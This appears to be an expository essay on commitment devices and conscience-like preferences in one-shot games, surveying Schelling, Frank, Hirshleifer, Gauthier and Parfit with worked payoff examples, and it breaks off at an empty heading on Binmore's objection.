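# Commitment devices and conscience-like preferences in one-shot interactions

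## The commitment problem in games played once

A commitment device is anything that makes it impossible or unattractive for an agent to take an option later, and so changes what others do now. A signed contract is a familiar example. Economists, biologists and philosophers have asked whether a conscience can also serve as a commitment device. They ask whether people will deal with someone who would feel bad about cheating when they would refuse to deal with a purely selfish person, and whether this helps explain why such feelings exist. The question is hardest for one-shot interactions, in which a cheat has nothing to fear afterwards because the parties will not meet again and nobody will report their conduct to later partners.

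A merchant wants a loan from a lender he has never met. Both gain if he borrows and repays, but once he has the money, he does better by keeping it. A lender who foresees this will refuse the loan. *The Emotional Moves of a Rational Actor* (Reed and DeScioli, 2017) uses this example to illustrate the usual solution, a contract under which the law punishes default. By agreeing to be punished if he defaults, the merchant wins the lender's trust. Without courts, he would still get the loan if guilt would keep him from defaulting and the lender could tell. Repaying costs him money, but without his capacity for guilt he would never have received the loan.

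Akdeniz and van Veelen (2021), in *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment*, state the puzzle in terms of fitness, or reproductive success. Unselfish behaviour lowers a person's fitness, but being committed to it can raise their fitness because other people, out of self-interest, treat a committed person differently.

### Three small games

Game theorists usually state the problem of cooperation as the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each decide whether to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. Each of the four possible payoffs has a conventional letter.

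| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | R (reward) | S (sucker's payoff) |
| You defect | T (temptation) | P (punishment) |

In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, a player receives T for defecting against a cooperator, R if both cooperate, P if both defect, and S for cooperating with a defector, where T > R > P > S. Because T is higher than R and P is higher than S, defecting gives a player more whatever the other player does. But because R is higher than P, two defectors each end up worse off than two cooperators would. These payoffs are material, meaning money, resources or reproductive success, and don't include how a player feels about them. A player acts to maximise her subjective utility, which may include guilt, anger or a liking for fairness. If her guilt at cheating a cooperator outweighs the difference between T and R, she will cooperate with anyone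 she expects to cooperate, even though the material payoffs are unchanged.

For players who care only about the material payoffs, mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which each player does as well as he can given what the others do. Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, explains that the concept matters because players could not all keep believing a prediction that was not an equilibrium, since at least one of them would have reason to act differently.

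In the prisoner's dilemma, the players move simultaneously, whereas in a loan one party moves first and has to wait for the other's response. Akdeniz and van Veelen think that games in which players move in turn are closer to typical human interactions, which involve planning ahead and working together. In their simplified trust game, a trustor has 3 euros and can either keep it all or send it all to a trustee. Money sent is doubled, so the trustee receives 6 euros and then sends back 0, 2, 4 or 6.

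Backward induction solves the game by starting with the last move and working back. A trustee who cares only about money keeps all 6 euros if the trustor sends her 3. She foresees this and doesn't send them, so she ends with 3 euros and he ends with 0. If he is certain to send back 4 euros and she knows it, she trusts him and both gain, because she ends with 4 and he ends with 2. Of the amounts he can choose to return, 4 is the smallest that makes sending worthwhile for her. If he could commit only to returning 2, she would lose money by sending, so she would keep her 3 euros.

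Game theorists call the outcome of 3 and 0 subgame perfect. A subgame is whatever remains of a game once everyone has seen the moves so far, and in a subgame perfect equilibrium the players are in Nash equilibrium in every subgame, including the ones they never reach. Those unreached subgames matter in the ultimatum game, where a proposer suggests a division of 4 euros, in whole euros, and a responder accepts or refuses it. If the responder refuses, neither gets anything. A responder who wants only money takes 1 euro over nothing, and doesn't care whether he accepts or refuses an offer of 0. If the players do not randomise, there are two subgame perfect equilibria. In one the proposer keeps all 4 euros, and in the other he keeps 3 and the responder gets 1.

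Now suppose the responder announces that she will refuse anything under 2, and the proposer offers 2. This is also a Nash equilibrium, since the proposer would get nothing by offering less and has no reason to offer more. But it rests on a threat that the responder would not want to carry out, because she would rather accept 1 euro than get nothing. Subgame perfection therefore rules it out. If the responder instead resents unfair offers so much that she prefers getting nothing, her threat is credible and the equilibrium survives. A proposer who knows she has this preference offers her half.

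Akdeniz and van Veelen point out that the responder does best to commit to the highest minimum she can, even if that is more than half. If she would refuse anything below 3 of the 4 euros, the proposer still prefers keeping 1 euro to getting none. So commitment does not inherently favour fairness or the common good. It raises the pair's total from 3 euros to 6 in the trust game, but only moves money from one player to the other in the ultimatum game.

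### Schelling on giving up an option

The economist Thomas Schelling worked out this logic in the 1950s, applying it to house sales, wage disputes and military threats rather than conscience. Schelling (1956) wrote in *An Essay on Bargaining* that in bargaining "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". His example is a man who values a house at $20,000 and wants to pay $16,000. The seller knows the buyer would pay more, so swearing that he won't doesn't help him. But suppose he makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. At $16,000 he comes out $4,000 ahead. At any higher price he gains less than $4,000 and owes $5,000, so he would rather go without the house. His claim that he won't pay more is now true, and the seller must accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

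Schelling also saw how such a device can fail. The seller may track down the third party and pay him a modest sum to call off the bet. If the seller never learns of the bet, the buyer has limited his own options and gained nothing.

The size of the penalty also matters. Schelling (1980), in the reissue of his 1960 book *The Strategy of Conflict*, works through a game in which a player can commit himself only with a penalty greater than 2 units. With a smaller penalty he would still break his word, and his opponent can see this, so he loses the penalty and gains nothing from it. The same reasoning determines how strong a conscience must be in the euro games. A trustee holding 6 euros gains 4 by keeping everything instead of sending back 4, so his guilt must outweigh 4 euros. A responder who turns down an offer of 1 euro gives up only that euro, so fairly mild resentment is enough to make her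 refuse.

Most of Schelling's cases are threats, but he also devotes a section to promises, the part most relevant to conscience. He notes that the legal privileges of corporations include the right to be sued. Nobody wants a lawsuit, but this right gives a firm the power to make a promise, which it needs to borrow money or sign a contract. In another example, a kidnapper would like to release his prisoner, and the prisoner would gladly promise not to inform on him, but neither can find a way to make the promise binding. Schelling suggests that the prisoner might confess to something shameful, or do it in front of the kidnapper, so that the kidnapper could blackmail him into silence. The prisoner would not need to do this if his conscience would make him keep his word and the kidnapper could see that it would.

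A threat that works never has to be carried out, but a promise that works has to be kept. Schelling notes that the more certain a threat's fulfilment, the less likely it is that anyone will have to fulfil it. If proposers believe in the responder's temper, they make her fair offers, which she accepts, and her temper costs her nothing. The honest trustee, however, gives up 4 euros each time someone trusts him. The test is therefore harder for honesty than for anger, since the honest person gives something up in every dealing that goes well.

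### Outer devices and inner ones

Contracts, deposits and bets are external commitment devices because the penalty for backing out comes from outside the agent. With guilt and anger, the penalty comes from within. Fessler and Quintelier make the same distinction in *Suicide Bombers, Weddings, and Prison Tattoos*, calling the first kind objective commitment and the second subjective commitment. They class reputation as objective because other people impose the loss, even though it only influences a person who cares about his good name.

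Schelling mentioned the inner kind of commitment device in passing. He wrote that someone making a threat may pretend to want revenge enough to act against his own interest, but that this option is most readily open to "the truly revengeful". Reed and DeScioli imagine a house seller who responds to a low offer with a trembling voice, then storms out and slams the door. If he is really angry enough to lose the sale rather than give way, he may get a better price than if he were calm. After Schelling, the economist Robert Frank built a theory on the idea that natural selection shaped passions such as love and rage to serve as commitment devices. The inner device that matters most for trust between strangers is a conscience-like preference, which is a stable preference for honesty, promise-keeping or reciprocity that people act on even when they would gain more by cheating.

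Fessler and Quintelier object to calling emotions commitment devices. For them, a device is an action that someone takes to keep himself to a course, as Odysseus did when he had his crew tie him to the mast. Describing anger this way, they say, splits a person into a strategist who uses the feeling and a subject who has it. This is a fair objection to the idea that people give themselves a conscience for profit, but the evolutionary argument does not require a strategist. If people with the feeling do better than people without it, the feeling spreads, regardless of what they think it is for.

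Inner commitments have some practical advantages. People carry them everywhere, and they work where there are no courts. They also involve no third party for the other side to buy off, as Schelling's house seller might. But people are good at finding reasons why a promise doesn't apply to the case at hand, and they can't let others inspect their guilt as they could a contract. Fessler and Quintelier argue that outer commitments are more reliable signals.

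### Repetition, reputation and kinship

Most explanations of cooperation do not rely on commitment. If two people are likely to meet again, each can punish the other for cheating, so honesty is in their self-interest. Schelling described this kind of trust, in which future agreements are worth more than what a party might gain by cheating now. He added that people can sometimes create it within a single deal by splitting the deal into parts. For example, two donors who have each agreed to give a million dollars if the other does can pay in small instalments, so that neither ever risks more than one instalment. Some researchers think decency towards strangers is a by-product of repeated interaction, because one-shot interactions were once too rare for people to treat them differently. Akdeniz and van Veelen doubt this. People could treat one-shot interactions differently by following a simple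 rule of cheating at first and cooperating only once a partner turns out to be a lasting one. In experiments, people also distinguish rather well between games that are likely to continue and games that are not.

Reputation extends the same incentive to third parties. If nobody learns what was promised or what was done, no one's good name is at risk, and one-shot interactions exclude reputation by definition. But talk about a person's past can also inform a stranger about his character. In that case, the talk lets the stranger recognise a commitment, while something else keeps the person to it. For that reason, Akdeniz and van Veelen count several well-known models of reputation in favour of the commitment theory.

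A tendency to help relatives can spread because relatives share genes. Under Hamilton's rule, it spreads when rb > c, where r is the relatedness between helper and recipient, b is the benefit to the recipient and c is the cost to the helper. This explains much of the kindness within families, but none of the kindness towards unrelated strangers.

Population structure is a broader term for any departure from random matching, such as when neighbours deal mostly with neighbours. Since neighbours are often relatives, much of its effect comes from kinship. But where individuals compete as locally as they cooperate, a helped neighbour's extra offspring crowd out other related neighbours, and altruism gains nothing. Akdeniz and van Veelen observe that neither kinship nor population structure explains why a responder refuses a low offer in the ultimatum game, because her refusal leaves both players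 poorer.

Partner choice is hard to separate from commitment, and it can be treated as one of two ways commitment can benefit the person who is committed. A trustor choosing between two trustees will pick the one who feels bound to send money back. In the ultimatum game, partner choice has the opposite effect, because a proposer would rather deal with a responder who is less easily offended. Commitment can also help without partner choice, by changing how an existing partner behaves.

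### Two conditions

A disposition to give up material gain can benefit the person who has it in a one-shot interaction only if it binds. The trustee with 6 euros must actually send back 4, because a warm feeling towards the trustor is worth nothing to either of them if he then keeps the money. Others must also respond to the disposition, so they must be able to detect it, at least roughly, and have something better to offer those who have it.

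In the trust game, an honest trustee returns 4 euros and a selfish one returns nothing. A trustor who cannot tell them apart will risk her 3 euros only if she thinks that more than three in four trustees are honest. If she does, she sends the money to either type, which leaves an honest trustee with 2 euros and a selfish one with 6.

Akdeniz and van Veelen concede that once committed people are common, a newcomer who only seems committed can have the advantage. They set this problem aside and argue that because people do refuse unfair offers and return money to those who trusted them, evolution must have made commitment possible in some way. This is a reasonable ground for believing that people have such dispositions, but it doesn't explain how the dispositions persisted despite competition from mimics, agents that show the signs of a conscience without having one. Akdeniz and van Veelen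 suggest that "how did we manage to commit?" may be a more important question about human evolution than why people cooperate in prisoner's dilemmas.

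## Frank's model: honesty that others can partly see

Robert Frank set out to explain how honest people can survive alongside mimics. In *Passions within Reason*, Frank (1988) credits Schelling, George Akerlof and Jack Hirshleifer with seeing before him that an irrational disposition can pay. He says none of them worked out how other people would know that someone had the disposition, and he saw explaining this as his own contribution. Akdeniz and van Veelen, who build on Frank's work, think it has played a "surprisingly modest role" in the scientific debate.

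Frank (1987), *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, opens with the example of a blush. A blush can expose a lie and embarrass the liar, but in dealings that require trust there can be "great advantage in being known to be a blusher". The sign doesn't have to be reliable to be useful. Frank compares it to a forecast of a 20 per cent chance of rain, which is worth knowing about if you are planning a day outdoors.

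He also uses a thought experiment to show that people already judge character this way. He asks readers to imagine they have lost an envelope containing $1,000 in cash, with their name on it, and to think of someone other than a relative or spouse who would certainly return it. Most people can, and according to Frank, in *Ruthless Self-Interest Is Not a Good Business Strategy*, they usually name an old friend. They can't be relying on direct evidence, because they would never have found out if the friend had kept such an envelope before. Frank thinks they rely on their sense of how bad the friend would feel about keeping it. He concedes that they may be wrong, and that plenty of trusted people have let their friends down. The experiment shows only that most people accept his main assumption.

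### Three kinds of sign

The model has two types of people, honest and dishonest, who pair off for a single dealing. The dealing is a prisoner's dilemma with T = 6, R = 4, P = 2 and S = 0 (the numbers here and below are illustrative). An honest player cooperates in every dealing she enters, because her guilt at cheating would outweigh the 2 units she could gain. A dishonest player always defects. The honest player's only decision is whom to deal with. The type that earns more becomes more common, because it leaves more offspring or attracts more imitators. The honest share of the population is h.

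With perfect signs, every dishonest person in Frank's *The Evolution of Defectors and Cooperators* has the letter D on his forehead. Honest people avoid anyone with the letter and earn 4 by dealing with each other. The dishonest can deal only with each other and earn 2. As long as honest people can find one another, these payoffs are the same whether honest people are common or rare, so the dishonest die out.

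If there are no visible signs of honesty, people pair up at random. Let h be the share of honest players. An honest player earns 4 when she meets another honest player and nothing otherwise, which averages 4h. A dishonest player earns 6 from honest partners and 2 from dishonest ones, which averages 6h + 2(1 − h), or 2 + 4h. He earns 2 more than she does at every value of h, so honest players die out. Everyone then earns 2, although each would earn 4 if all were honest.

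In practice, some dishonest people show the same signs as honest people. Suppose nine in ten honest people look trustworthy, but so do one in ten dishonest people. How reliable the look is then depends on h, the share of the population that is honest. By Bayes' rule, the chance that someone who looks trustworthy is honest is 0.9h divided by 0.9h + 0.1(1 − h). This is 90 per cent if half the population is honest, but 50 per cent if only a tenth is, because equal numbers of honest and dishonest people then look trustworthy.

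Everyone would rather have a partner who looks honest, so people who look honest deal with each other, leaving the others to deal among themselves.

| Honest share | Chance that a partner with the look is honest | Chance that a partner without it is honest | Honest players earn | Dishonest players earn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 1% | 1.80 | 2.24 |
| 50% | 90% | 10% | 3.28 | 2.72 |
| 83% | 98% | 35% | 3.66 | 3.66 |
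| 99% | 99.9% | 92% | 3.96 | 5.70 |

When nearly everyone is honest, most people without the look are honest too, so a dishonest person without it finds an honest partner to cheat about nine times in ten. As dishonest people become more common, they make up more of the group without the look and start meeting mostly one another, so they earn less. The two types earn the same when about 83 per cent of the population is honest. Above that share dishonest people earn more, and just below it honest people do, so the population returns to the same mixture after a small disturbance.

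This result has two limits. If fewer than about 17 per cent of people are honest, too many of the people with the look are dishonest, and honest players decline in number until they disappear. So a free but fallible sign can sustain honesty only if enough people are already honest. The overlap also can't be too large. If eight in ten honest people and three in ten dishonest people had the look, the dishonest would earn more whatever the share of honest people.

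### The cost of looking

Frank adds that judging character takes effort. If nobody ever cheated, nobody would bother to look closely at a partner, so cheating would become very attractive. He therefore expects a balance between people who have the feelings and people who pretend to.

In a simple version of the model, an honest player can pay 1 unit to make sure that her partner is honest. If she pays, she earns 4 − 1 = 3. If she doesn't, she takes a partner at random and earns 4h on average, where h is the share of honest players. The two payoffs are equal when h is 3/4.

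When honest people are more common than that, checking isn't worth the money. At h = 0.9, an honest player earns 3.6 without checking and 3 with it, so none of them check. Dishonest players can then cheat any honest player they meet. They earn 2 + 4 × 0.9 = 5.6 on average, and the honest share falls. At h = 0.5, an honest player who didn't check would earn only 2, so they all check and earn 3. The dishonest can then pair only with each other, so they earn 2 and become rarer. The population therefore moves towards three honest people in every four, whether it starts above or below that share.

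Once the population reaches this mix, honest players earn the same on average whether or not they check, and the mix stays constant if two-thirds of them check. A quarter of the time, a dishonest player then meets an honest player who doesn't check, and earns 6. The rest of the time he is paired with another dishonest player and earns 2. His average is 3, the same as an honest player's. Honesty therefore survives in this model, but honest people earn no more than cheats. They earn 1 unit less than they would in a wholly honest population, and they lose that unit either to checking or to cheats they didn't check.

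With a checking cost of c, the honest share settles at 1 − c/(R − S). Cutting the cost to half a unit raises the honest share from 3/4 to 7/8, which fits Frank's claim that a society has more defectors when character is costlier to detect. At a cost of 2, honest players who check earn no more than dishonest players earn from each other, and at any higher cost honesty dies out.

The temptation payoff T does not appear in the formula. Raising it from 6 to 10 leaves the honest share at 3/4 and only increases the proportion of honest players who check, from two-thirds to five-sixths. The honest player's loss from meeting a cheat does affect the honest share. If S were −4 instead of 0, honest players would keep checking until seven in eight people were honest. *Mindreading and Manipulation in an Ecology of Prisoner's Dilemma Games* credits Frank with the general point that investment in scrutiny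 should grow with the harm cheats do. It adds that investment in manipulation should also grow with the gains from cheating, which could produce an arms race. The simple model leaves this out because the dishonest never get better at pretending. Later formal work on mimicry takes up the problem.

The model also assumes, generously, that an honest player who spends 1 unit on checking gets an honest partner even if only one person in a hundred is honest. If she had to spend 1 unit on each stranger she checked, she would check 1/h people on average and earn 4 − 1/h. This is never more than the 4h she would earn without checking, so honesty would die out. At half a unit per stranger, checking can be worthwhile again, and the mixture settles at about 85 per cent honest, but honesty spreads only if at least a quarter of the population is honest to begin with. Frank's mixture therefore requires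 checking that takes little of the payoff, and probably some way for honest people to find each other.

Harrington (1989) commented on the 1987 paper in the *American Economic Review*, and Frank (1989) replied there. Both pieces are titled *If homo economicus could choose his own utility function*.

### Why emotions are hard to fake

Frank lists the signs by which people read feelings: posture, breathing, the pitch and timbre of the voice, sweating, the tension of the facial muscles, and the movement of the eyes. We know from a clenched jaw and a red face that someone is furious, even if we don't know why. Most of us can tell a forced smile from a real one without being able to describe the difference.

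Frank borrows from biology to argue that such signs are hard to fake. Monarch butterflies taste foul, and predators have learned to avoid their wing markings. The viceroy has similar markings and, on Frank's account, a less unpleasant taste, so it gets the protection without using resources to produce the poison. But if any butterfly could copy the markings perfectly, immediately and without using resources, copies would outnumber monarchs and predators would have no reason to avoid the pattern. Since monarchs and viceroys have coexisted for a long time, perfect copying must be slow or require substantial resources. Frank reasons similarly that if the signs of emotion were useless, people would have stopped relying on them long ago.

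That inference is reasonable but indirect. It moves from the fact that people trust these signs to the conclusion that the signs deserve some trust, without explaining what makes them hard to fake. Collins (2012), in *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason*, admires the book but is troubled by this step, because faking emotion seems easy to him and many psychopaths manage to appear trustworthy. Cheats may stay rare because people eventually find them out, but Collins points out that reputation would then explain much of what Frank attributes to the signs.

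Frank doesn't claim that the signs are perfect. He recalls that Neville Chamberlain came away from meeting Hitler in September 1938 convinced that Hitler would keep his word, despite the ruthlessness Chamberlain thought he saw in his face. Frank also thinks some feelings are easier to fake than others, and that we are more likely to catch someone faking anger than someone faking pleasure.

A trustworthy sign does not have to burden everyone who gives it, the way a large deposit does. In *Cost and conflict in animal signals and human language*, Lachmann, Számadó and Bergstrom (2001) constructed examples in which signals stay honest without reducing the sender's payoff, even though the two sides have conflicting interests. Frank's model depends on how much a liar would lose by faking the sign. In the game above, a dishonest player who passes for honest earns 6 instead of 2, so faking must reduce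 his payoff by more than 4 units to deter him, while an honest player can show her open face without losing anything.

Binmore (2006) rejects the idea altogether in *Why Cooperate*. He places Frank in a line of thinkers going back to Joseph Butler, who tried in 1726 to answer Thomas Hobbes's claim that self-interest largely explains human cooperation. Binmore sides with Hobbes. He has heard the claim about involuntary facial expressions before, including from the philosopher David Gauthier, and describes his reaction as "a weary sense of déjà vu". Experiments can test whether people can read one another's intentions, and Frank ran one himself.

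### Why the feeling has to be real

An opportunist would like to look honest to the people who matter and cheat everyone else. Frank's standard case is the tip in a restaurant in a distant city. The waiter has already served the meal, the diner will never come back, and nobody he knows will hear about it. Tipping there only loses him money, whereas a tip at his local restaurant might get him good service on later visits.

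Frank thinks the diner should leave the tip anyway, for a selfish reason. Behaviour shapes character as well as reflecting it, and few people can cheat often and keep the feelings that make them honest at other times. The waiter's anger can't hurt the diner, but if he keeps not tipping, he will gradually become someone who doesn't mind cheating, and people at home may notice the change even though they never learn about the tips. Being honest may therefore be necessary for appearing honest, or may at least help. Frank says he is less irritated about paying income tax when others evade it, since he can regard the tax as an investment in his own honesty. He admits he doesn't know whether the investment returns more than he could safely steal from the government.

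The weak point is how far a habit spreads from one situation to another. A person might be scrupulous with friends and careless with waiters for a lifetime without ever becoming careless with friends. Frank grants that honesty depends on circumstances. The friend who would return your envelope might keep one with a stranger's name on it, and someone who would return $1,000 might pocket $50,000. Collins observes that people also adjust their conduct to the rewards and the chance of being caught, which suggests that they act on both calculation and conscience.

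In a one-shot interaction, however, only conscience can hold a person back. Frank likens feelings such as guilt to a tax on certain behaviour. A person can still cheat, but will feel guilty afterwards. In the game above, a player whose guilt would take 2.5 units from her payoff is honest, because cheating gains her only 2. If the temptation payoff rose from 6 to 7, she would cheat. "Honest" and "dishonest" are therefore convenient labels for people whose guilt is large or small compared with the gain from cheating.

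Frank's argument holds whether people inherit these feelings or learn them. He thinks some are inborn, but the model requires only that people who have them tend to look different from people who don't.

### Affection behind promises, anger behind threats

Hirshleifer gave a parallel account in *On the Emotions as Guarantors of Threats and Promises* (1987), in which affection backs promises and anger backs threats. Affection can have the same effect as guilt because it makes the other person's losses painful. Suppose a player values each unit her partner receives at some fraction, a, of a unit of her own. Mutual cooperation is then worth 4 + 4a to her, while cheating is worth 6 because her partner gets nothing. She will keep a promise to cooperate if a is more than one half, so she doesn't have to care about her partner as much as she cares about herself.

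Frank illustrates anger with an example in which Smith wants to steal Jones's $200 briefcase. If Jones presses charges, he will get the briefcase back and Smith will go to jail for 60 days, but Jones will lose $300 in earnings for a day in court. Going to court would leave him $100 worse off than letting the matter drop. Jones is about to move to another city, so he has no reason to build a reputation for toughness. If Jones cares only about money, Smith can steal the briefcase safely. But if Jones would give up a day's pay, or even a week's, to see justice done, and Smith knows it, Smith will leave the briefcase alone.

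Hirshleifer (1993), in *The Affections and the Passions*, separates two kinds of emotion. Affections are lasting goodwill or ill will towards particular people. Passions are responses to what someone has just done, such as anger at an unfriendly act. Either kind can induce a selfish person to cooperate, within limits, and Hirshleifer takes *King Lear* as a case in which goodwill fails. One possible explanation is timing. A selfish child who expects a loving parent to share out the family's wealth later has a reason to behave well and help it grow. Lear hands over his kingdom at the start, so his two elder daughters have nothing more to gain from him. His anger doesn't help him either, because he no longer has the power to act on it.

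Economists are still studying how emotions make threats effective. *Credible Threats* (2025) presents a theory in which spoken threats work through beliefs and emotions, and can change behaviour dramatically where standard analysis predicts no effect.

Hirshleifer also argues that any such theory must show that emotional people gain materially from their emotions, because feeling better is not enough for them to survive in competition with rational, selfish people. Jones's temper meets this condition because it saves his briefcase. Someone who loves an ungrateful friend and keeps giving him money may be perfectly content, but he is poorer than he would be if he cared less, and his contentment does not help his disposition spread.

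## Whether a rational agent would choose to have a conscience

In Frank's account, people don't choose whether to have the feelings that make them honest. Frank asked whether those who have them do well enough for honesty to survive. The philosopher David Gauthier asked instead whether a self-interested person who could choose her own character would choose to be honest. It is harder to show that she would, because she has to see the advantage for herself and must still be acting rationally later, when she keeps a promise that she would gain by breaking.

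For years Gauthier thought nobody could show that a rational agent would choose to have a conscience. In 1967 he wrote that a person who needs a non-moral reason to be moral cannot have one, because it seemed paradoxical that considerations of advantage could justify accepting a real disadvantage. He took this back in *The Incompleat Egoist* (Gauthier, 1983).

### Straightforward and constrained maximisers

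In *Morals by agreement*, Gauthier (1986) addresses a problem raised by Thomas Hobbes's "Foole", who sees why it is reasonable to make agreements but not why he should keep one when he would gain by breaking it. Hobbes's remedy was a ruler who punishes people for breaking their agreements. Gauthier calls this an external constraint because it changes a person's options or what he can expect from them, and he can still choose whatever is best for himself. Gauthier thinks morality is an internal constraint, which leaves the options and their values alone and changes how the person chooses among them.

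He therefore compares two characters. A straightforward maximiser always does what is best for himself, given what he expects others to do. A constrained maximiser cooperates with people she expects to cooperate, although she would gain more by cheating them, and defects against everyone else.

An agent would always do better by cheating if her partner's choice were fixed, but his choice may depend on what kind of person he takes her to be. Gauthier applies this to one-shot interactions by supposing that each person will face such a conflict only once in her life. If people can reliably read one another, two constrained maximisers will cooperate and each earn R, while an egoist will earn only P. A constrained maximiser who meets an egoist does no worse than another egoist would. Gauthier concludes that an egoist who sees this has a selfish reason to become a constrained maximiser.

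### How well people must read each other

Gauthier calls real people translucent, because others can judge their intentions better than by guessing but not with certainty. Whether constraint benefits a person then depends on how often people misjudge each other's intentions, and Gauthier derives a condition under which it does.

Let r be the share of constrained maximisers in the population. Let p be the chance that two of them recognise each other and cooperate, and q the chance that a straightforward maximiser fools a constrained partner and exploits her. In all other meetings both players defect and earn P.

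A constrained maximiser gains R − P whenever she meets another and they recognise each other, and loses P − S whenever an egoist fools her. On average she earns

P + rp(R − P) − (1 − r)q(P − S).

A straightforward maximiser earns more than P only when he exploits someone, so on average he earns

P + rq(T − P).

Her average is higher than his if

p/q > [r(T − P) + (1 − r)(P − S)] / [r(R − P)].

If T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, and half the population are constrained maximisers, the top of the fraction is 2.5 and the bottom is 1, so p must be more than 2.5 times q. The required ratio rises as constrained maximisers become rarer.

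| Share of constrained maximisers (r) | p/q must exceed | If p is 1, q must be below |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.06 | 49% |
| 50% | 2.5 | 40% |
| 25% | 3.5 | 29% |
| 10% | 6.5 | 15% |
| 1% | 51.5 | 2% |

A constrained maximiser in a mostly selfish population has few chances to gain from cooperation and many chances to misjudge an egoist. However common her own kind becomes, the ratio p/q must still exceed (T − P)/(R − P), which is 2 here and is always more than 1 because T is larger than R. Among opaque people, she can't tell the types apart, so she is as likely to cooperate with an egoist as with someone like herself. This means p can't be higher than q, and constraint is never the better choice.

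Suppose p is 90 per cent and q is 30 per cent. If half the population is constrained, constrained maximisers earn 1.75 on average and straightforward maximisers earn 1.60. If only a fifth is constrained, constrained maximisers earn 1.12 and straightforward ones earn 1.24. Constrained maximisers do better only when more than a third of the population is constrained. The character a rational person should choose therefore depends on the characters other people already have, and in a society of egoists each person would be right to remain an egoist. Frank's model has a similar threshold.

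Gauthier accepts that whether constraint is advantageous depends on the facts. He expects people who want to cooperate to get better at reading others and at making their own disposition known. Egoists have just as much reason to get better at hiding theirs. An egoist might also do best by only pretending to be constrained, which in the formula means raising q. Gauthier replies that others may see through the pretence, or that keeping it up may be too great a strain, so being a genuine cooperator may be the best way to get the benefits, though he doesn't claim that pretending is never advantageous.

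### Parfit's objection

Suppose that p and q are favourable and that a person has made herself trustworthy. Her partner has already cooperated, nobody will hear what she does next, and she would get 5 by cheating and 3 by keeping faith. Gauthier holds that keeping faith is still rational, because she acts from a disposition that it was in her interest to have. In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (2001), Derek Parfit accepts that it can be in people's interest to be trustworthy, and rational for them to make themselves so, but denies that it must then be rational to act on the disposition.

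One of Parfit's examples comes from Schelling. A robber threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drag that makes him temporarily insane, so that threats no longer work on him and the robber has no reason to stay. Taking the drug is rational, but while it lasts, the man beats his children because he loves them and burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. Gauthier replied that these crazy acts are rational, since they convince the robber that threats are useless. Parfit then changed the story so that the robber sees the man take the drug and knows what it does. Now the man gains nothing by burning the manuscripts, yet Gauthier's view has the very implausible implication that burning them is still rational, because he does it from an advantageous disposition.

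Gauthier changed his position in response to another of Parfit's cases. Two people live on a desert island, and one keeps threatening to set off a bomb to make the other his slave. The other protects himself by becoming someone who ignores threats. Then, in a momentary lapse, the bomber threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. Gauthier once accepted that it would be rational to ignore even this threat and die. He later said that a person needn't stick to a disposition once he no longer has reason to believe that acquiring it made his life go better. Parfit replies that the disposition may have saved the man's life some time ago, in which case acquiring it did make his life go better, and Gauthier's revised view would still require him to refuse to hand over the coconut.

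Parfit suggests a formulation that avoids this result, on which it is rational to act on a disposition only if having it is in one's interest at the time. The islander can then hand over the coconut. But the change undermines the case for keeping promises. A trustworthy person benefits from her character while negotiating an agreement, but once her partner has done his part, she would be better off without it, at least for long enough to break her word. Parfit allows that someone already negotiating her next agreement may have a reason to stay trustworthy, but she has no such reason in a one-shot interaction.

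Gauthier also argued that people would do better if they accepted his theory of rationality instead of the standard one, on which a rational act is the one that is best for the agent. Parfit reports Shelly Kagan's objection that if the standard theory is true, Gauthier's is false, because the two conflict. Kagan adds that if the standard theory is false, it doesn't matter that it implies people would be rational to believe Gauthier's.

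Parfit seems to me to win this exchange, but it settles less than it might appear to.

The standard theory, like Gauthier's, recommends that people become trustworthy if they can and would gain by it. Its defenders disagree with Gauthier only about whether the later act of honoring that trust is rational. A partner deciding whether to trust someone mainly needs to know whether she will honor it. But whether the act counts as rational becomes important if people can't form an intention to do something they believe will be irrational.

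### Kavka's toxin and McClennen's resolute choice

Gregory Kavka published a puzzle about such intentions in 1983, which Somers (2010) quotes in *Kavka's toxin puzzle*. An eccentric billionaire shows you a vial of toxin that would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay you a million dollars tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink it tomorrow afternoon. You don't have to drink it to be paid. If you form the intention, the money will be in your account hours before the time to drink the toxin.

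Levy (2009) explains in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle* why Kavka thought you would fail. By tomorrow afternoon you will either have the money or not, and drinking can't change that. You will have no good reason to drink, and the pain will be a reason not to. You know all this tonight. If nobody can intend to do what he believes he will have no good reason to do, you can't form the intention, so you can't win the money.

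A selfish trustee is in much the same position. A trustor would send him money if she could see that he intended to repay her, but if Kavka is right, he can't form that intention.

Gauthier replies by comparing whole courses of action. Intending to drink the toxin and then drinking it gets you a million dollars and a day's illness, which is better than no money and no illness. It would be better still to form the intention, collect the money and then change your mind, but Gauthier says you can't plan this, because if you plan to change your mind, you don't intend to drink. He thinks you should reconsider only if carrying out the plan would leave you worse off than if you had never made it.

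Levy answers that the best course of action may include an irrational step. Gauthier judges a course by comparing its outcome with that of the alternative. By the same standard, you should compare drinking the toxin with not drinking it, and drinking brings you only pain.

Edward McClennen defended what he called resolute choice, a position close to Gauthier's. A myopic planner considers only what she wants now. A sophisticated planner predicts what she will want later and adopts only plans she expects to carry out, so she can't win the million. A resolute planner chooses the plan with the best result overall and then carries it out, without asking at each step whether she would now prefer something else. McClennen argued that the resolute planner does better by her own standards than the sophisticated planner does, and doesn't have to spend resources on an external device to bind herself.

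She does do better, but by the afternoon she already has the money. If she cares only about money and comfort, it is unclear why she should then drink. MacIntosh (1991), in *Preference's Progress*, makes this objection to Gauthier's constrained maximiser. Before her partner chooses, the best disposition for her to have is a cooperative one, but after he has cooperated, the best is a disposition to defect. If she is free to drop her resolution, she should, and a partner who foresees this won't cooperate. If she can't drop it, she will cooperate, but only because the disposition forces her to. That would make her a safe partner, but it wouldn't show that keeping her resolution is rational.

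### Binmore's objection

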